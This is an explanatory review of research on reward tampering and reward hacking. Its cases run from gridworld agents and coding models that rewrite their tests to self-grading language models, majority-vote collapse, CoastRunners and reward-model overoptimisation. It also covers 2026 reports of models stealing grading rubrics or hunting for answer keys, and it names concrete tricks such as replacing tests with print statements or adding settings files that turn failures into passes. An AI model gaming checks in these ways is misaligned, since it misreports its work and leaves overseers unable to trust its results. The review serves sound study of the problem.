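The experiment used an 8 × 8 board, a starting length of 4 and a gamma of 0.9, so the right-hand side is 60. One version had *k* at 1.5 and *u* at 4, and another had *k* at 6 and *u* at 8. According to the paper, the second version meets both conditions, but (6 − 1)/0.9 is only about 5.6. To meet the first condition, *k* would have to exceed 55, and the second condition would then require a single drug seed to fill almost the whole board. Taking discounting into account gives a less demanding bound, since even if a snake ate a normal seed on every step, its discounted future reward would equal only ten seeds. *k* would still have to exceed 10 to meet this bound.

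These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for addiction, so it could have appeared anyway. In the tests, agents in both drug versions ate slightly more drugs than normal seeds, but the difference was not significant. They scored lower than agents in a baseline where the drug did nothing, but that baseline was also an easier game because the drug didn't lengthen the snake. The experiment had no version in which the drug lengthened the snake but earned no extra reward, so it can't separate the effect of inflated reward from the effect of a harder game.

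The snake's drug was also milder than the drugs in the theory of addiction that inspired it, which produce a learning signal that never fades, no matter how well the brain learns to expect it. The snake's drug produced an ordinary reward, whose value Q-learning can learn correctly. The results are weak evidence for addiction, and they do not show an agent inflating its own reward.

### A bucket that hides dry tomatoes

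*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) tests tampering more directly, using nine small puzzles for conventional reinforcement learning agents. Five of the puzzles have two scores, the reward that the agent observes and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In Tomato Watering, the agent should keep tomato plants watered, but it can also use a bucket that creates a false report by making every plant look watered.

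In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the puzzles to text and gave them to four language models. The models had no training on the puzzles, and the prompt did not explain the goal, the rewards or the safety rules.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
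| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Three models recorded more reward than their watering merited, which is consistent with using the bucket. The scores don't show that any model was trying to raise its reward. A model that used the bucket all the time could have recorded far more, and a model that doesn't know its goal may step on an unfamiliar square for many reasons.

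Another puzzle shows why it is risky to infer an agent's intentions from its score. In this puzzle, the agent should not avoid or disable a switch that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved a high hidden score, but its written reasoning showed that it had accepted shutdown by accident, because it mistook the interruption square, marked "I", for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the puzzles. Tomato Watering was not one of them, so these runs test the gaming of faulty rules, not tampering. In Boat Race, an agent should complete laps but receives reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. The larger models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned them about 22 points while their hidden score stayed near zero. In another puzzle, encouraging exploration in the prompt only delayed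 the exploit. A small bonus for varied output did not prevent the exploits, and a larger one made training collapse. Unlike the agents with the reset button, which never settled on much of a strategy, these models settled too early on a mistaken one that earned reward.

### Language models that edit their reward code

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes the best-known test with language models. Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty. The models first learned to echo a user's political views. Later they could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. In the final task, which the researchers used only for testing, a model could edit a copy of the code that computed its own reward.

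The models edited the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%) and tried to hide the edit in 7 of those. A comparison model that had not trained on the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the same rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Training for harmlessness barely affected the rate, while training the models out of flattery reduced it substantially but not to zero.

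Training never rewarded these models for editing reward code, so the result is evidence that learning one kind of cheating can lead to another. It doesn't show what happens after a successful edit, because the higher reward was never used for further training. The researchers also made tampering easier to consider by telling the models that they were in training and giving them a private space to plan in.

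McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the sequence with GPT-4o-mini, replacing the political questions with philosophical ones. Ordinary training produced no reward tampering in three runs, but two of those runs stopped early because the model had produced too few successful cheats to train on. The researchers then collected training examples by showing the model its score after a failed attempt, asking it to reflect and letting it try again. In two of three runs with these examples, the trained model edited its reward function in rare cases, even when it had no chance to reflect during the test.

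Reflection also had a large effect without any further training. GPT-4o-mini never falsified a checklist in 10,000 single attempts at one task, but it did so in 2% of conversations that allowed repeated reflection. Other models reached rates as high as 97%. However, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini edited its reward function when given the same opportunity to do so. Repeated feedback made it easy for models to discover some ways to cheat, but it did not lead models without the earlier training to tamper with their reward.

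In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the Denison experiment "weakly plausible" evidence of reward hacking. The rating refers to the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. Three reviewers were cautious about whether the experiment measured the right thing, covered enough of it and applied outside the laboratory. Their main objection was that ordinary training may never include such a sequence of tasks that reward cheating.

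That objection is a good reason not to treat 0.14% as an estimate for deployed models, but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that training on milder cheating can lead to reward tampering. The review's search ended in August 2025, so it does not include a later experiment that did not use the training sequence.

### Coding models that rewrite their tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. In one condition, the models could overwrite the function that ran the tests. The prompt didn't tell them to do this, but training rewarded a pass however they achieved it.

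| Model | Rewrote tests, trained with access | Solved, trained with access | Solved, trained without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The researchers evaluated solutions with the tests locked, so the low scores reflect a real loss of programming performance. This loss occurred because training on inflated reward had replaced useful training. Phi-4-mini's performance also fell on a separate set of programming problems, from 68.2% to 57.3%.

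The models rewrote the tests during two separate periods of training. In the first 10 or so steps, they often rewrote them but put in real checks that their own programs then failed. This may have been little more than a coding habit, since programmers often write tests alongside their programs. The models then went back to attempting the problems. After about step 25, they began replacing the tests with statements that only printed a message, and these rewrites succeeded.

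How easily the models could earn reward by solving problems properly affected whether they returned to tampering. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them properly, but the weaker Llama model still went back to rewriting tests. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step, both models returned to tampering sooner.

The training method, GRPO, helps explain this, because it reinforces a rare fake success most strongly when there are no real ones. The models wrote 16 programs for each problem. If all the programs in a group compile and a share *p* of them pass, each passing program has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). If only one passes, by rewriting the tests, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9. If eight others pass honestly, its advantage is only √(7/9), or about 0.9, and the honest solutions get the same advantage.

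Wu and Tang also tried lowering the reward for suspected shortcuts. They compared the models' internal activity on sentences that described taking a shortcut with their activity on paired sentences that did not, and used the difference to score each attempt. The most effective version multiplied the reward for attempts with above-average scores by a number between 0 and −1. This reduced test rewriting to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama, and raised their rates of real solutions to 12.0% and 5.1%.

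Such a penalty can also deflate the reward for honest work, because honest work can score above average. But it made almost no difference to the performance of models trained without access to the tests. Wu and Tang acknowledge that locking the tests is still the simpler remedy. They left the tests unlocked only to study what training would do.

### Learning to tamper and tampering unprompted

An agent can learn to tamper through reward even when the experiment's instructions don't mention tampering. The table separates the influence of instructions from that of reward in the studies where the agent had a way to tamper.

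| Study | What the agent could alter | Did the prompt encourage it? | Did training reward it? | Did the agent tamper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metoyer | Its internal needs | No prompt | Yes | In all 80 DoorKey runs |
| Çağatan and Zhao, Tomato Watering | What it observed | No | Not on this puzzle | Probably, in three of four models |
| Anthropic | A copy of its reward code | It told the model it was in training | Only milder cheating | In 0.14% of trials |
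| McKee-Reid and colleagues, no extra training | Its reward code | It asked for a higher score | No | Never |
| Wu and Tang | The tests that set its reward | No | Yes | In 79–99.9% of answers |

The coding models provide the strongest evidence that an agent can learn to inflate its reward. They changed the tests, were rewarded for it in training, and became worse at solving the problems. The reset-button experiment shows that making an action that changes the reward available can be enough to ruin learning, but the agents pressed the button too haphazardly to count as having learned a tampering strategy.

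Evidence for unprompted tampering is weaker. The coding models needed no instruction, but they found the trick through random variation in their answers, and training then reinforced it. This matches Turner's account, in which reward can create a habit in an agent that had no prior wish for reward. The models in the Denison experiment came closer to tampering on their own initiative, because they had been rewarded for many related acts but never for tampering itself. Two tests let models with no earlier training in cheating edit their reward function. Neither the reflection test, with 640 conversations, nor the test of the Denison experiment's comparison model, with 100,000 trials, produced any tampering. Three of the gridworld models, which also had no extra training, probably tampered, though perhaps by accident. The models in both reward-editing tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the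 results don't predict what a more capable model would do.

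## Language models that grade their own work

Wu and Tang's coding models gained control of their reward by overwriting the tests. Some training methods give a language model that control from the start by letting it judge its own answers.

Developers have language models grade their own work because outside judgement is scarce. Training on mathematics problems requires the correct answers, and training on programming requires good tests, which take time to write. Summaries and stories have no answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) add in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that a model meant to surpass people will eventually have to train on problems whose answers nobody knows. The model's own judgement, by contrast, is easy to obtain for every task.

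A training program can turn that judgement into a reward in several ways. The model can grade its answer, such as 0.8 out of 1, and the program uses that grade as the reward. The model can instead accept or reject an answer, for a reward of 1 or 0. It can also answer the same question many times, and the program then rewards the most common answer or the ones the model was most confident about.

### Why the top grade always pays

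Africa and Ting analyse the most direct form of self-grading, in which each of the model's actions consists of an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the implemented reward. Their lemma covers any system that meets three conditions: rewards lie between 0 and 1, every situation offers an action that records an average reward of 1, and no honest action records an average reward above some *r* less than 1.

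The proof compares two returns. An agent that always awards itself the top grade has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can beat that because 1 is the maximum reward. An agent that acts honestly now earns at most *r* for this step. Even if it awards itself the top grade ever after, the later steps add at most γ/(1 − γ). The top grade therefore wins by at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

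If honest work earns 0.2 and gamma is 0.9, the model's return is 10 if it awards itself the grade and at most 9.2 if it works honestly. The difference of 0.8 is the same for every value of gamma, including zero. Short-sightedness, which Cohen and his co-authors consider as a safeguard against tampering, does not help here, because awarding the grade takes no effort and brings the reward immediately.

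The lemma predicts inflated grades but not bad answers. A good summary and gibberish earn the same reward if both get a grade of 1, so the reward doesn't favor either. The lemma also describes the best policy, which training may not find, as Metoyer's reset-button experiment showed.

### Paying a model for its grade

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a simple policy-gradient method. The models had three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions.

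| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from rewarding the model for its grade rather than from asking for one.

On summarisation, the average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. Llama's recorded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

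For summaries, "accuracy" was an external ROUGE score, which measures how much of its wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores badly, and few summaries score near 1. A model could give a decent summary a fair grade of 0.7 and still show a gap of 0.5. Much of the 0.55 gap may therefore come from comparing two different scales.

The comparison between conditions is more informative because both used ROUGE. Rewarding the model for its own grade widened the gap by about 0.37. If accuracy in the Honest condition was also about 0.20, roughly 0.22 of the increase came from higher grades and 0.15 from worse summaries.

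The gap was smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage more inflation because honest work on them looks less rewarding. A simpler possible explanation is that higher accuracy leaves less room for inflation. A grade can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can show a gap of at most 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time. In the Honest condition, the gap on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative, so the models were not overrating themselves on those tasks when the grade did not set the reward.

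Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But the reward in this condition came only from the grade, so a correct answer could raise it only if the model tended to grade correct answers higher. Mistral may already have been able to do single-digit sums and kept that ability. The training method subtracts a running average of past rewards, so once nearly every grade is 1, further training barely changes the model.

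Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation, but it requires an external score, which the developer was trying to avoid. It also doesn't make the grades accurate. In the Honest condition, the reward doesn't depend on the grade, so training doesn't push the model to correct an overconfident one. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even if they didn't affect its reward, if it understood that people use them to decide whether to trust or deploy it. Their experiment used two small models and one very simple way to cheat, and didn't test this.

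### Convincing the judge

A model can also inflate its reward without choosing a dishonest grade. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer school mathematics problems and then judge whether each answer was right, without seeing the correct answer. Training taught the models to prefer answers they had accepted over those they had rejected. The required answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

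Before training, the model accepted 72% of its own answers, and 21% were correct. After two rounds, it accepted 94%, and 20% were correct. At least part of the increase in acceptance came from mistakes that looked more convincing after training. When Zhou gave the new answers to a copy of the judge from before training, it accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65%.

Models that had taken no part in the training also accepted many of these wrong answers. A Llama model accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel that passed an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong answers. Adding judges does little good when they all accept the same kind of plausible mistake. In a comparison run that rewarded a match with the true answer, the judge's approval hardly outpaced accuracy.

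Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before using the one under review cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, from 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the problem. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false approvals can't exceed its own error rate. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, false approvals stayed at zero.

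However, that error rate was only about 7%. The judge could solve 93% of the problems that the answers got wrong, evidently because the restrictive format applied to the answers but not to the judge's working. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the general limit that a judge with no reference answer can grade only as well as it can solve the task. The remedy is therefore weakest on problems the model can't yet solve, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. The remedy also assumes that there is one right answer to write down.

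Open-ended tasks have no single correct answer to check against. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a separate judge scored answers against a rubric, a list of marking criteria, but the model still graded its own work inside its answers. As training went on, the answers increasingly included claims that they met the rubric, even when the required derivation was missing, and the judge could give these answers high scores. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that story-writing models trained on their own verification inserted stray characters into the text. The first sentence of one story has "__+#" where a word or phrase should be.

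*SERL* (Ou, 2026) replaces absolute grades with comparisons between pairs of a model's own answers. This prevents the simplest kind of inflation, because not every answer can win. The method raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.37% to 59.90%. But another language model judges the answers on that benchmark, so part of the improvement could come from the kind of persuasiveness that Zhou measured.

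### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority voting rewards a model's answers without having the model grade them. For each problem, the training program collects several attempts, finds the most common final answer and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt with that answer. This is reasonable because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, with 32 attempts per problem. With two training sets, it did about as well on unseen tests as a model trained on the true answers. With a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the recorded reward shot up. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question.

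This policy maximizes the reward, since identical answers always agree. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked a similar collapse in a smaller model, which ended up answering "1" to almost everything. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer was 1.

### What happens when the majority is wrong

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. Five attempts give 12, two give 15, which is correct, and one gives 9. The table shows the reward for each attempt and the advantage that GRPO would calculate from the vote and from the true answer.

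| Answer | Attempts | Implemented reward | Intended reward | Gap | Advantage from vote | Advantage from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.29 | 1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The same vote inflates the reward for the five wrong attempts that answered 12 and deflates it for the two correct attempts, which answered 15. Training therefore makes 12 more likely and discourages 15 exactly as strongly as the wrong answer 9. The average reward error is only +0.375 because the inflation and deflation partly cancel.

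*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures to distinguish the effects involved. One of them, *noise*, is the average size of the error, ignoring its direction. Here seven of the eight rewards are wrong by a full point, so the noise is 7/8.

Their *coupling* measures how closely the reward follows the model's own answers. It is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used in training and the reward that those answers would have produced. When the model's vote sets the reward, the two rewards are identical and coupling is 1. If an accurate verifier set the reward instead, the two rewards would differ on seven attempts and coupling would be 1/8.

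The third measure is the skew between over-reward and under-reward. It is the ratio of under-rewarded to over-rewarded attempts, here 2/5, or 0.4, minus the ratio that random errors would produce. Random errors affect right and wrong attempts at the same rate, so the second ratio is the number of right attempts divided by the number of wrong ones. A negative result means the errors lean towards over-reward.

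The skew can mislead when it is calculated from a single problem. Here, two attempts are right and six are wrong, so random errors would give a ratio of 0.33. The skew is 0.4 − 0.33 = +0.07, which suggests a slight lean towards under-reward. Suppose a second problem has six correct attempts out of eight and a correct vote, so it adds no reward errors. Across both problems, eight attempts are right and eight are wrong, so random errors would give a ratio of 1. The skew is then 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, a clear lean towards over-reward.

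Tan and colleagues then trained a small model on arithmetic with artificial errors in the reward, changing one measure at a time. More noise slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. At a fixed noise level, the model did worse when more of the errors were over-rewards. Their explanation is that rewarding a right answer too little weakens training towards that answer, while rewarding a wrong one too much trains the model towards the mistake. High coupling reinforced the answers the model already tended to give, which helped when the majority answer was right and did damage when it was wrong.

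### How the loop feeds itself

Once a wrong answer has won the vote, it is more likely to win the next one. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use the exponential formula for training with a KL penalty of weight β to calculate how fast this can happen. Attempts that agree with the majority get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If each round of training starts from the previous round's optimal policy, the odds grow by that factor every round.

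With beta at 1, the share of attempts giving the answer 12 would rise from 62.5% to 82%, 92% and then 97% over three rounds, while the share giving the correct answer would fall from 25% to about 2%. In practice, updates move only part of the way to each round's best policy, but beta can also be much smaller. Shafayat and colleagues used 0.001, which hardly restrains the model.

The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, but in practice it sometimes does. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward. Its preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred.

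*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how accuracy can rise even if training mostly reinforces a model's existing beliefs. All the problems in a training batch change the same network weights. Correct votes on different problems tend to push the weights in a common direction, while wrong votes push them in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. In one model's first training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

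They tested this idea by corrupting the true rewards in two ways. Reversing each reward with a probability of 20% shrinks the expected update to 60% of its size but doesn't change its direction. Reversing a fifth of the rewards by a common rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, did much more damage. The cosine between the corrupted and true updates, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29. When the rule reversed about 31% of the rewards, the cosine was negative.

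Early in training, a model makes different mistakes on different problems, and they largely cancel, but a habit like answering "1" to everything can't cancel because it repeats the same mistake on every problem. Wilson and colleagues examined only the first 20 or so steps of training, long before the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, so their result doesn't show that voting is safe over a long run. Even in those early steps, training with true answers raised the share of 500 test problems with a correct majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while voting raised it to only 77.2%.

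The early gains also depend on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several models and found that majority voting gave lasting improvements only to those with extra mathematical training. A Llama model that had failed did improve when the researchers trained it on worked examples of reasoning first.

### Rewarding confidence

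A program can read the model's confidence directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without taking a vote. This method needs only one attempt, and it also works for code, where two correct solutions may have almost no lines in common.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tried four such measures on programming problems. Training with one of them reached 16.6% accuracy after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps of training on real tests. Performance then levelled off or declined with all four. By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens (words or parts of words) to between 731 and 1,049, while the model trained on real tests still wrote about 5,300. Short answers scored as more confident because they gave the model fewer places to be uncertain, but the model had stopped doing the reasoning that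 hard problems require.

How a model collapses depends on the reward formula. He et al. found that rewarding raw probability tends to make answers shorter, while rewarding low average uncertainty often makes the model pad its answers with repeated words, which are easy to predict. In tests by Rahman et al., a confidence reward led to collapse in every setting.

Asking the model how confident it is may be no better. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model rated its confidence, from 0 to 100, in its answers to 300 school mathematics problems. The ratings had almost no correlation with whether the answers were correct (rank correlation 0.019).

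### Loosening the loop

Tan and colleagues' main remedy, RLER, trains two models together and pools their attempts in one vote, so that neither model's confidence alone determines the reward. When the vote is close, the reward depends more on each answer's share of the votes than on which answer won. At the end, RLER merges the two models into one. The table gives results on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

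| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model as judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of the vote | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Confidence (INTUITOR) | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

RLER recovers most of the gain in average accuracy that comes from training with true answers. But every method without true answers, including RLER, left the model solving fewer problems in eight attempts than it could before training (last column). All of these methods except the model as judge still raised average accuracy, which suggests that they made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes and somewhat worse at the rest. Adding a second model helps only where the two models make different mistakes, and Zhou's panel shows how easily judges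 can make the same ones.

Other remedies slow the loop or stop it early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on several tests, so a developer with true answers to 1% of the problems can tell when to stop. Training on the easiest third of the problems, which can be identified by how much the model's own answers agree, delayed the collapse for at least three passes through the data. In experiments by He and colleagues, training never collapsed with 128 problems or fewer but always did with 512 or more. With so few problems, the model settles on an answer to each one and then has little left to learn. Using so few problems suits adapting a model to a small test, but not large-scale training.

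A more direct fix takes the labels from a frozen copy of the model, so that training can't influence later votes. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, this was much more stable than voting with the current model and worked about as well. But Wilson and colleagues found that, although their frozen labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, the resulting updates contained far less of what the model would have learned from true labels. The frozen copy's mistakes are also permanent. *Don't Peek at the Answer* keeps the voting but blocks training from acting directly on the words of the final answer, and its model stayed nearly as accurate as one trained on true answers.

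All of these remedies still take the reward from what the model already believes. Checking the answer some other way adds new information, and it works best when checking is much easier than solving. In a study by He and colleagues, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the combination is hard, but checking it takes only simple arithmetic. The model judged its own solutions. Its verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as it began to exploit them, but they then recovered, and its true success rate kept rising. The model-as-judge row in the table above shows what can happen on competition mathematics, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it.

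Votes can also be combined with outside checks. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, and it gives extra weight to votes that pass a check with an external tool. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the vote only selects a candidate answer, and the model earns the reward if a formal proof confirms it. Rewarding the majority answer when no proof was found did worse than plain majority voting, because it rewarded agreement on the problems where the check had failed. Giving no reward in those cases avoided reinforcing mistakes, but the model then learned nothing from those problems.

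## High scores without the intended result in current AI agents

A model that grades itself can inflate its reward. An agent can also score high without achieving the intended goal even when it cannot alter the reward function, the function runs exactly as written, and its inputs are accurate. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, a motorboat in the computer game CoastRunners.

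In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players race round a course but earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each circuit to hit them as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

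The boat earned every point under the game's rules, but the score was inflated as a measure of racing, because circling endlessly does nothing to win a race. When people play, points usually go with progress because a player who is trying to win hits the targets along the way. Training searched through behaviour that ordinary players wouldn't bother with, and found a way to score without progressing. OpenAI suggested that human demonstrations or a little human feedback might have kept the boat on the course, but warned that these methods could also have faults.

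### Why the highest score contains the most error

A score can overstate results even if it has no loophole and is right on average. Suppose the score for each attempt is its true quality plus a random error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a single attempt, the average error is zero.

Now make 100 attempts and keep the one with the highest score. The variances add up to 2, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a winning score of about 3.5. How much of that is quality depends on the share of the variance that comes from quality:

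expected quality = score × 1/(1 + 1) = score/2

The winner's quality is therefore about 1.8, and the other 1.8 of its score is error. The winner is much better than a typical attempt, but someone who could see quality directly would have picked an attempt with a quality of 2.5.

A rare flaw in the scoring does more damage. Suppose one attempt in 100, regardless of quality, triggers a bug that adds 10 points.

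| Attempts | Winning score, no bug | Its quality | Winning score, with bug | Its quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

The bug usually doesn't come up in 10 attempts, but in 100 there is a 63% chance that at least one attempt triggers it, and an attempt that triggers it almost always wins. Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the winning attempt's average score from 2.9 to 7.9 but lowers its quality from 1.0 to 0.8. Reinforcement learning repeatedly makes a similar selection, since it generates many attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

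### Pushing a reward too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in language models. A *reward model* is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used one large reward model, called "gold", as a stand-in for the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and eventually fell.

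They described the curve using *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original:

picking the best of *n* attempts: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. Picking the best of 100 attempts gives a *d* of about 1.9, and picking the best of 10,000 gives 2.9, so *d* grows slowly with the number of attempts. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger values of *d*. Larger reward models trained on more data allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell.

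Learned reward models still sometimes give high scores to behavior their developers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures. Training made such answers more common, and OpenAI then used some of them to train later models, which strengthened the tendency.

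For coding agents, the reward often comes from a program that runs tests. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard programming problems. The test program had three known flaws. A submission could end the tests early and signal success, return an object that counted as equal to any expected answer, or add a settings file that turned reported failures into passes. These tricks falsify the test report, so they are a form of reward tampering, although the model never edits the reward function. A second, stricter grader blocked all three tricks but was not used in training.

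When the prompt described the tricks, the pass rate under the flawed grader rose for all four models, while the pass rate under the strict grader stayed near zero. Gao and his co-authors saw real quality improve before it declined, but these models showed no such initial improvement. This is probably partly because the problems were so hard that honest work earned little reward, as was also the case for the coding models that Wu and Tang trained.

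*Correlated Proxies*, a paper by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan presented in 2025, distinguishes hacking from other kinds of score inflation. Its definition starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human play, and requires the reward to correlate with the true goal in the situations that policy visits. Optimising the reward counts as hacking if the result does worse on the true goal than the reference policy did. By this definition, the boat is hacking, because it finishes fewer races than ordinary players. Picking the best of 100 attempts is not hacking, even though half the winning score is error, because the chosen attempt's quality of 1.8 is well above the average of 0. The classification depends on the reference policy, since the circling boat does no worse than a boat that steers at random and also never finishes.

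### How often agents cheat

NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as a problem that arises in training. But most published rates of reward hacking come from evaluations, where the score may never be used to train the model. The definition of cheating also varies between evaluations, so their rates are not comparable.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested in June 2025 whether an instruction could stop the behaviour. Rogero reprints the results.

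| Addition to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which may mean that the samples were small. If METR ran each prompt 20 times, the difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs. The results are therefore weak evidence that any of these sentences helps or that the request for intended methods backfires. But none of them came close to solving the problem. Hu and colleagues similarly found that, during training, instructions not to cheat delayed cheating and made it less common but didn't prevent it.

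MIRI's review, published in September 2026, uses a broad definition. It counts any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores well without being the intended behaviour. Its cases from 2026 include:

- In tests covering February and March, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode. It used elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.
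- In March, Anthropic reported 18 runs in which the same model worked out which benchmark it was taking and went looking for the answer key. Two of the attempts succeeded.
- In June, the coding company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

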